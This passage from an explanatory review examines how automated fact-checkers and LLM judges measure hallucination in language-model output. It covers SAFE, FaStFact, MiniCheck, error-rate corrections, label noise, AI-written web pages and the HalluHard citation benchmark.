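A comparison with professional fact-checkers comes closer to addressing Marcus's objection. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled, as the title indicates, but they did not use SAFE, and PolitiFact's six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" requires finer judgements than SAFE's two labels.

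SAFE does well on simpler material. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them, FActScore's automatic version on 70.0%, and their own checker, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE first reads one Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search for each fact the page does not support. It cost about $0.07 per answer, while SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost half an hour. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, or irrelevant ones that misled the judge.

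### FaStFact: memory first, then whole pages

Wan and colleagues built FaStFact to avoid searching for easy claims and to search more thoroughly for hard ones. A language model reads a long stretch of the answer, lists its verifiable claims and labels each from memory. Three of the labels are definite: supported, non-supported and irrelevant. The other three are likely supported, likely non-supported and unsure. FaStFact accepts a label without any search if it is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability. For a claim $x$ and a label $y$, this confidence is

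$$C = P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In GPT-4o's answers, FaStFact settled about two thirds of the claims this way.

For the remaining claims, FaStFact searches the web and downloads whole pages. The pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with 24 for the snippets that SAFE and VeriScore use. FaStFact then selects the passages that share the most distinctive words with the claim and passes them to a verifier.

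One of Wan and colleagues' examples is the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore retrieved snippets with scattered growth figures for other periods and labelled the claim as having insufficient evidence. FaStFact retrieved a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and correctly labelled the claim refuted. But the reason it gave, that growth varied from year to year, is compatible with an average of 27%. The sales figures refute the claim because they imply average growth of about 37% a year.

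To test FaStFact, ten annotators spent over 500 hours on 400 answers from four language models. They agreed with FaStFact on 92.9% of claims when the only labels were supported, non-supported and irrelevant. Wan and colleagues also compared each checker's overall score, a variant of F1@K, with the score based on the human labels.

| Checker | Average score (human labels: 0.792) | Average tokens per answer |
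|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

The comparison with human labels favours FaStFact because the annotators corrected its claims and verdicts instead of starting from scratch. The average scores match closely, but the errors are larger within some groups of answers. FaStFact scored biographies at 0.677, while the human labels gave 0.522. It scored another group, which included advice and essays, too low by a similar amount.

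### When the checker shares the mistake

A confidence threshold flags only low-confidence claims, so it misses false claims that the model generates with high confidence. Suppose a chatbot wrongly writes that Marie Curie died in Paris because its training data linked her strongly with the city. A checker trained on similar data may have equally high confidence in the claim, and if it relies on memory, it will mark the claim as supported.

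A high accuracy figure gives little protection against this. If 5% of a text's claims are false and the checker is wrong about exactly those claims, it is right 95% of the time and still misses every error. The risk depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same things, which the agreement figures for FaStFact don't measure. Shared errors could explain FaStFact's inflated scores for biographies, but so could other faults.

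Searching reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a model still has to interpret the results. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models faced with conflicting information favoured their own memory, or text they had written, over the evidence they retrieved. Using a checker from a different developer might help, although models from different companies are trained on many of the same web pages.

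### No evidence is not evidence against

A lack of evidence for a claim doesn't show that it is false. When a score counts both unsettled and contradicted claims as "unsupported", readers can't tell how many are known to be wrong. Wan and colleagues' annotators labeled the two groups separately, and the table gives each as a share of all claims.

| Answers | All unsupported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
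|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 37.7% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| General questions | 22.5% | 9.0% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Explanations of concepts and objects | 14.4% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Open questions, advice and essays | 10.8% | 1.7% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| Specialist questions | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

Most of the unsupported claims in biographies were false, compared with fewer than one in five in answers to specialist questions. Counting every unsupported claim as an error would therefore overstate the known errors far more in the specialist answers.

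Missing evidence can still count against a claim if the source would be expected to contain it. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks, and $m$ the probability that the source would mention it if it were true. If the source never contains false claims, then after a search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 80% and the source would almost certainly include the fact, with $m$ at 95%, finding no mention of it lowers the probability to 17%. For a minor detail with $m$ at 10%, the probability only drops to 78%. Min and colleagues put both kinds in one category when they analysed PerplexityAI's errors. One was the claim that Julia Faye was in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned. The other was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. A film's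 page usually names its main cast, but few actors' pages list their donations.

Checkers also differ in their default verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. SAFE labels the claim "not supported", and CoVer labels it "refuted". *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about news and politics, uses the opposite default. Its raters marked a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous. An invented detail that can't be checked would therefore count as an error under SAFE but as true under NewsBench. The raters all had fact-checking experience, but even with this rule their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard.

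A system may return a verdict of "not enough information" even when it has the evidence it needs. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test with small collections, the system gave this verdict to 34 claims that the evidence did settle, and in 33 of those cases it had all the necessary evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information".

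### Obscure facts and recent changes

Arbore did work at *Românul*, but the fact is obscure. A checker that searched all of Wikipedia could confirm it from the newspaper's page, and a cautious model relying on memory would mark the claim as uncertain and pass it to a search. A checker with only Arbore's page can't distinguish this job from an invented one at another newspaper, so it gives both the same verdict. Models that write about little-documented people therefore lose points for true statements as well as false ones, which matters for women in fields where the web has less about them.

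Facts that changed recently cause a different problem. Suppose a town's mayor resigned on 10 November. A chatbot that named her as mayor on 1 November was right, but a checker that searches the web in December may find her successor and mark the answer wrong. The same answer on 20 November would be out of date, as were some of the answers Full Fact examined, but an old web page could still support it. The checker's own memory is the riskiest source here, because if its training ended before the resignation, it may confidently reject the new mayor's name.

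A checker can avoid the first mistake by recording when the answer was written. Wilde and colleagues gave their raters and their AI judge this date so they could judge claims by what was known at the time. *OpenFC* (2026), a checker that searches the open web, goes further by instructing its model to use only information available up to a set date. With either approach, finding out whether an old answer is still correct requires a second check against current evidence.

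### Sources that disagree

If two reliable sources disagree, the accurate verdict may be that the evidence conflicts. The instructions for the judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) require this verdict when some passages establish a claim, others contradict it, and nothing, such as a later correction, resolves the conflict. The judge also must not favor one side because its passages are repeated or copied. Models perform poorly on such cases. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in a recent competition on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

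Zhang and colleagues' system, CoVer, always picks a side when the evidence on a claim conflicts. They tested it on 33,686 posts from the social network X on which volunteers had written opposing notes. CoVer rates each note from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, whether details such as names and dates match, how reliable it is and how much information it contains. It averages each note's four ratings, adds up the averages on each side and chooses the side with the higher total, counting a tie as "refuted".

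Adding up the ratings lets several weak notes outweigh a good one. For example, three copies of a note rated 0.4 total 1.2, which is more than one note rated 0.9. CoVer has an extra check that can block a wrong "supported" verdict, but no equivalent for a wrong "refuted" one.

CoVer was right on 86.0% of the posts, but the correct label was "refuted" for 81% of them, so a program that always answered "refuted" would do almost as well. Its balanced accuracy was only 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels reflect which notes other users rated as helpful. The volunteers' most common disagreement was over whether the post needed a note at all, and in many cases they were not arguing about facts.

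### Web pages written by models

A web page can look like independent evidence even if a language model wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A tool that detects AI-written text flagged about 16% of the pages the chatbots cited. The tool can make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the evidence is false.

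Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as AI-written pages become more common. They took 1,000 questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each, and gradually added up to twenty pages that a small model had written by combining material from the original ten and optimising it for search engines. When AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. The accuracy of answers based on these results hardly changed, staying at around 68% with a standard keyword search.

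The stable accuracy is less reassuring for a fact checker than it seems, because all twenty new pages drew on the same ten originals and so added no independent confirmation. If three independent pages each have a 20% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that all three contain it is 0.8%. If two of the pages are rewrites of the third, that chance can be as high as 20%.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added pages in which a model had deliberately replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. With keyword search, these pages made up 19% of the top ten results at the highest level of contamination. When a language model ranked the results instead, almost none appeared in the top ten. But these pages were written without the originals and often matched the question poorly. An honest mistake in a well-written page would be harder to filter out. If a chatbot's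 claim that Marie Curie died in Paris reached one website and other models rewrote that page, a checker could find ten sources that all repeated the same error.

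## Verdicts: how a checker decides and how often it errs

After a checker finds a page about Marie Curie's death, the verifier decides whether the page supports the claim that she died in Paris. Some verifiers are small models trained only for this task, and others are general language models prompted to do it.

### Entailment models, MiniCheck and LLM judges

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. "Curie died in Haute-Savoie in 1934" entails "Curie died in 1934" and contradicts "Curie died in Paris". It neither entails nor contradicts "Curie was an inspiring teacher". An entailment model learns to recognise these relations from labelled pairs of texts, as the classifier in FEVER did.

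To check a claim $c$ against a document $D$, such a model returns a score $M(D,c)$, usually between 0 and 1. The checker accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. If there are several documents, it uses the highest score, so one supporting document is enough. A claim that needs facts from two documents can fail unless the checker joins the documents first.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argue that earlier entailment models often overlooked part of a claim or failed to combine information from separate sentences. They created training data to correct both faults. GPT-3.5 split each claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. For "Curie died in Haute-Savoie", the pair might be "Curie died in Passy" and "Passy is in Haute-Savoie". GPT-4 then wrote one document that contained every sentence and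 so supported the claim, and others that each omitted a sentence and usually didn't support it. Tang and colleagues also made examples by deleting sentences from real documents. They trained their best model on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of documents and claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by the documents. On this benchmark, MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier specialised model. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting the claims further raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4.

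An LLM judge receives the claim, the evidence and instructions, and writes a verdict, often with its reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped almost every model tested. The best, OpenAI's o1, had a macro-F1 of 88.7%, compared with 81.2% for a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The gap was widest on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Small verifiers can also do poorly on unfamiliar material. When *PremiseCheck* (2026) used the same MiniCheck model to look for factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, its score for separating wrong comments from sound ones fell from 63.0 to 54.0, where 50 is guessing.

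In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact in November, and that the best averaged 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson's company has a system that puts each claim to two or three models and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. It scored 79.51%, effectively tying with the best decision model. The top score has risen only about four points since GPT-4's in 2024, although the benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset.

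### Claim by claim or the whole answer at once

Zhang tested whether an LLM judge does better when it lists claims before deciding. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Only the judge's instructions changed.

Each of three datasets had 200 questions with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference answer. In TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. In ASQA and QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, the other candidate contained only half of them. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1, one of the four judges.

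| What the judge does | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the candidate's claims and checks each | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Judges the whole candidate by a rubric | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| Lists the reference's claims and looks for each | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Lists both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

A judge that checks only the claims in an answer can miss omissions, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of the half answers in ASQA as partial when it listed the candidate's claims, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, checking the candidate's claims worked slightly better than the rubric for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

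Zhang then labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine of ASQA's half answers as supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but omitted its passage through Congress. With these labels, checking the candidate's claims did better than the rubric for every judge tested, and listing the reference's claims did worst. The leads were only one or two answers, and the labels came from one person. But the reversal follows from what the labels mean. If an omission counts as an error, the judge has to go through the reference. Factual precision ignores omissions, so a checker that reports it can check the answer's own claims.

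### How a checker's errors change the score

Suppose a text contains $N$ claims, and a share $p$ of them is true. The checker accepts a share $s$ of the true claims and a share $f$ of the false ones. It therefore accepts $psN$ true claims and $(1-p)fN$ false ones. Dividing by $N$ gives the precision it reports:

$$\hat{p} = ps + (1-p)f = f + p(s-f)$$

A perfect checker has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, and always reports $p$. Two of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones, so $s$ was about 0.89 and $f$ about 0.33. With those rates, the reported score would be too high for poor texts and too low for good ones.

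| Claims that are true | Precision the checker reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 89% |

Checker errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A gap of 10 points in true precision is measured as $10 \times (s-f)$, or 5.6 points. If a benchmark scores whole answers rather than individual claims, false alarms accumulate. Assuming the checker's errors are independent, an answer with 20 true claims would avoid false alarms only about 10% of the time ($0.89^{20}$).

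Leaderboards usually rank verifiers by balanced accuracy, $(s + 1 - f)/2$, where $s$ is the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and $f$ is the share of unsupported claims it accepts. Verifiers with different values of $s$ and $f$ can therefore get the same score. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while a MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy with those two rates nearly reversed. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and another MiniCheck model also had equal balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by about 12 percentage points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by about 11.

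### How two models can swap places

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model, the checker's errors narrow the gaps between scores but don't change their order. The order can change when the checker makes more errors on one model's claims. Godbole and Jia found that verifiers are more likely to reject a true claim if its wording differs from the source, and more likely to accept a false one that copies the source closely. A model that paraphrases its sources could therefore score lower than an equally accurate model that copies their wording.

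Suppose 90% of model A's claims are true and 85% of model B's are. Model A paraphrases heavily, so the checker accepts only 80% of A's true claims, compared with 89% of B's. It accepts 33% of each model's false claims.

$$\hat{p}_A = 0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.33 = 0.753$$

$$\hat{p}_B = 0.85 \times 0.89 + 0.15 \times 0.33 = 0.806$$

The checker puts B about five points ahead, although A is five points more accurate.

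Real comparisons don't always go this wrong. Godbole and Jia's two best verifiers misjudged 20% and 26% of the pairs of systems they compared, but they never ranked the significantly worse system higher. Every error was either reporting a significant difference where there was none or missing a real one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The difference between $s$ and $f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

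### Recovering the true share

If $s$ and $f$ are known, rearranging the formula gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction gives $(0.753-0.33)/(0.80-0.33) = 0.90$ for model A and $(0.806-0.33)/(0.89-0.33) = 0.85$ for model B, which correctly ranks A above B.

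An evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample of claims that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. Each model needs its own labelled sample, because the rates can differ between models. If the evaluator used B's rates to correct A's score, A would come out at $(0.753-0.33)/0.56 = 0.76$, and B's false lead would grow from five points to nine.

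The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test. Correcting with shared rates moved Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the 95% interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points, because dividing by a small $s-f$ magnifies every error in the estimates. Another method starts from the accuracy in the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

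Godbole and Jia also tried the correction, estimating the rates on one system's output and applying them to five others. The correction made the estimated error rates less accurate in three of four groups of texts. The results were especially bad when the rates came from the most accurate system, which had made few errors to estimate them from. If 5% of 300 labelled claims are false, the estimate of $f$ rests on 15 claims, and its 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points when the true $f$ is 0.33. Moving the verifier's threshold until its error rate matched the human one on the labelled sample worked better, reducing the average error in all four groups.

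### Planted errors

All these corrections depend on knowing which claims are true. One way to know is to start with correct text and add errors to it. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions from Google searches, each with a long reference answer. A language model paraphrased every answer and then wrote four more versions with more and more facts changed. In an answer about American independence, the model first changed the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version it wrote that the colonies had freed themselves from Spanish rule.

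They scored all 500 answers in three ways. LLM judges scored each whole answer against the reference. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, had GPT-4o-mini split both texts into claims and compare them. A cheaper variant used an open model to split the text and a small entailment model to compare the claims. The table gives the correlation between the score and the level of damage, so −1 is ideal. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the versions, while Pearson's coefficient also reflects how evenly the scores fall as damage increases.

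| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model plus entailment model (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

The judges were older open models, most of them small, so part of the gap could come from the choice of model. But Llama 3.3 was used in both roles, with a Kendall coefficient of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as the splitter in the cheaper variant. Claim-by-claim checking suits this task well because the number of failed claims rises with the number of planted errors, while a judge's overall score also depends on how much weight it gives each error.

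A high correlation doesn't make a score accurate. The test compares versions of the same answer, so a checker with $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.4$ could rank them correctly and still report precision far from the true value. The test also doesn't show whether the checker treats two models' writing styles equally.

Some of the planted errors left the main point of an answer intact, and others made the text contradict itself, which is easier to spot than an ordinary mistake. To check the errors' quality, Gharsallah and colleagues had two people compare the machine's damaged answers with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Neither source came out clearly ahead in 82.5% of the 80 pairs. But the two raters gave the same rating to only 41 pairs, and their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the conclusion that the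 machine's errors were as good as the expert's.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

Most rankings of verifiers rely on human labels for existing text. Seo and colleagues checked such labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example and explained their verdicts. If a model disagreed with the human label and three other LLM judges found nothing wrong with its explanation, two of the researchers reviewed the case.

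Among the 344 examples reviewed, the original label was wrong in 117, the right answer was debatable in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68. One debatable example depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United, which a football fan would know but the document didn't explain.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the debatable examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth of nine verifiers and o1 from third to second. Their scores had been within a point of each other, but afterwards o1 scored 85.4% and MiniCheck 81.2%.

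The method probably favours LLM judges. Human reviewers check an example only if at least one of four language models gives a verdict that differs from its label, so a wrong label stays in the test set when all four verdicts match it. The reviewers also read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. The share of bad examples, about 16%, doesn't apply to the original test sets, because Seo and colleagues had already discarded around 42% of the examples as too vague to verify.

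The review changed especially many labels in AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries. In the sample, 47 examples were labeled "unsupported" before the review and only 21 afterwards. Hobbs and Hinson also report their largest lead on this dataset, 76.45% against 70.1% for the next-best system. Without AggreFact-CNN, their average would be 79.8%, and the leading decision model's would be 80.6%. First place on the leaderboard may therefore depend on which system better reproduces some doubtful labels.

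### Missing from the reference, or false

A label can also be wrong because the judge tested a different property, such as faithfulness to a short reference instead of factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues studied 900 answers, which three small models gave to the same 300 questions. People judged 499 of the answers to be correct. The study's error counts can be converted into the $s$ and $f$ of the formula.

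| Verifier and instruction | Correct answers accepted ($s$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, reference only | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 84.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 83.2% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 89.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual correctness | 94.8% | 64.8% |

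The entailment model rejected almost everything because it applied the faithfulness rule strictly. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Llama 3 8B made the opposite mistake and accepted most wrong answers, particularly those from Mistral-7B. According to the human labels, Gemma had the fewest hallucinated answers (38%), followed by Llama (45%) and Mistral (51%). Llama's verdicts reversed this ranking, with Mistral at 13%, Llama at 21% and Gemma at 22%, even though the prompt gave the right definition.

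The questions were short and in English, and small models answered them, so the rates may differ for long texts or stronger models. One annotator provided all 900 reference labels. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.81.

### What human agreement can certify

An agreement of 0.81 is evidence that two annotators understood the instructions the same way and applied them consistently, but it doesn't establish that their labels are true. Two annotators who both wrongly believe that Curie died in Paris will agree on that claim. Two who follow a faithfulness rule will also agree with each other when they reject every correct detail that the reference lacks.

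Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the annotators were careless, the instructions were vague, or the cases have no single right answer. Seo and colleagues' reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round, but these were the examples most likely to be disputed. For the same reason, SAFE's 72% agreement with human annotators does not show which was right when they disagreed.

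Testing on claims with known answers measures accuracy directly, and Huang and colleagues used this method to show how often specialists err. Such a test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to plant.

Even specialists mislabel claims, so Huang and colleagues let the labels in their benchmark change. When a checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker must submit its evidence, and an expert or a trusted model decides whether to revise the label before the checker is scored. This can correct many mistakes, but only in labels that a checker disputes. If the annotator and every checker make the same mistake about a claim, the label stays wrong and the checkers' verdicts count as correct.

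## Checking in law, medicine, news and other fields

A biography suits claim-by-claim checking because it mostly states public facts that an encyclopedia is likely to contain. FELM, a benchmark from 2023, was an early attempt to cover other kinds of text. It collected ChatGPT's answers in five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, mathematics, reasoning, and writing and recommendations. A web search can settle most claims about world knowledge, but the error in a mathematical argument is often a step that doesn't follow from the one before, which a search won't reveal.

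Some errors also have worse consequences than others. A wrong date in a biography may do no harm, but a court can fine a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed a penalty of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

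### HalluHard: does the source exist, and does it say that?

A sentence that cites a legal case can be wrong because the case doesn't exist or because the case doesn't support the sentence. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer code. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from paper abstracts and published guidelines, and experts reviewed them.

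Each conversation has three turns. After the first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another. Every request tells the tested model to cite a source in the text for each factual statement.

The judge is also GPT-5-mini. It extracts claims that pair a statement with a source, then searches for the source in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough information. Unlike SAFE, which reads only search snippets, it opens web pages and PDFs and selects up to about 1,500 words relevant to the claim. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports everything the claim attributes to it. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

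Code needs a different unit of checking because an answer may define a function in one line and call it in the next. A judge that looked up the call by itself would wrongly mark the function as nonexistent, so Fan and colleagues have the judge read the whole answer. The answer fails if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function in a way the software doesn't allow.

They tested 15 model configurations without web search and two with it. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both ways.

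| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Code (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The average mixes two units, since the first three rows count claims and the fourth counts whole answers. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Even so, the rates are far above those for biographies and general topics. On three sets of such prompts, OpenAI reported rates of 1% or less for its best GPT-5 models when they could browse the web. HalluHard's questions cover more obscure material, and its test is stricter, because a true statement fails if the cited source doesn't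 contain it.

Search mainly removed invented sources. The last column of the table below is the total hallucination rate for research questions minus the rate of failed references, which leaves the share of claims whose source was real but didn't support them.

| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Source exists but does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% |
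| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited real papers but misreported them as often as before. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers, so part of Claude's lead may come from citing sources it could read.

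Error rates rose from turn to turn in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. But the simulated user in the legal conversations had instructions to ask specific questions about precedents and principles, so the later questions may simply have been harder. Error rates fell in code, where the follow-ups narrowed the task to fixing one function or one case.

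### How strict the citation judge is

HalluHard's judge gives no partial credit. One tested model cited a 1992 physics paper as pages 637 to 644. The judge rejected the reference because the publisher's record gives 645 as the last page, though a human annotator accepted it. In law, the judge rejected a real appeals court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Each rejection counts as much as one for an invented case, although a wrong page number is much less likely to cost a lawyer $110,000.

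The automatic judge can also be too lenient. A model cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns in brand names. The judge accepted the citation, but a human annotator found no such rule in the opinion. The judge is also instructed not to count a legal claim as a hallucination if the website blocks access to the source, so a model could benefit from citing pages that the judge can't open.

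Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the claims in ten research answers. The HalluHard judge matched their agreed labels for 97.0% of claims on whether the source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. SAFE matched 94.0% and 81.8%. With about 120 claims, the gap on the second question is about seven claims. Half of the cases that SAFE got wrong and the HalluHard judge got right were due to SAFE's lack of context. For legal claims, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The annotator was reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which may have raised the agreement.

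### Whether a test without search reflects real use

Most of HalluHard's results come from models without search, and how well they reflect real use is debatable. They are informative about applications built without a search tool, where the model has only its memory. They also cover more models than the results with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open models they tested had no built-in search.

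However, HalluHard requires a citation after every factual statement. A model without search has to recall case names, years and page numbers, or decline to give them. Few lawyers could recall these details, and none would need to. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal precedents can usually turn search on.

Fan and colleagues wanted questions that stay hard when a model can look things up, noting that GPT-5 with search already answers 95% of SimpleQA correctly. Given that aim, the figures with search (30% and 38%) are more relevant than those without it (60% and 54%). The no-search figures are still useful as a baseline, because they show that search helped a great deal with medical guidelines but made little difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers.

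### Medicine: when the error is in the reasoning

The medical questions in HalluHard are based on public guidelines, such as those from NICE, which advises the health service in England. But much of what doctors need to check is in a patient's record, which no web search can reach. A checker then has to test whether the output is faithful to the record, which may itself be wrong.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as output that is incorrect, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in ways that could change a clinical decision. Unlike factual precision, this definition accounts for an error's consequences. They tested 11 models on seven tasks. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine.

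When physicians examined the remaining hallucinations, they traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. Claim-by-claim checkers are weak at catching these errors, as with the false "because" in the sentence about polonium and Curie's 1903 prize. Suppose a patient developed a rash on Monday and started penicillin on Tuesday, and a model writes that the penicillin caused the rash. Each claim passes on its own because the record contains both events, but a doctor who believes the penicillin caused the rash may later withhold it when the patient needs it.

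Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination because, they say, those errors reflect a different ability. This makes the measurement cleaner, but in medicine it would leave out the largest group of errors that Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom about 92% had come across medical hallucinations and 85% thought they could harm patients.

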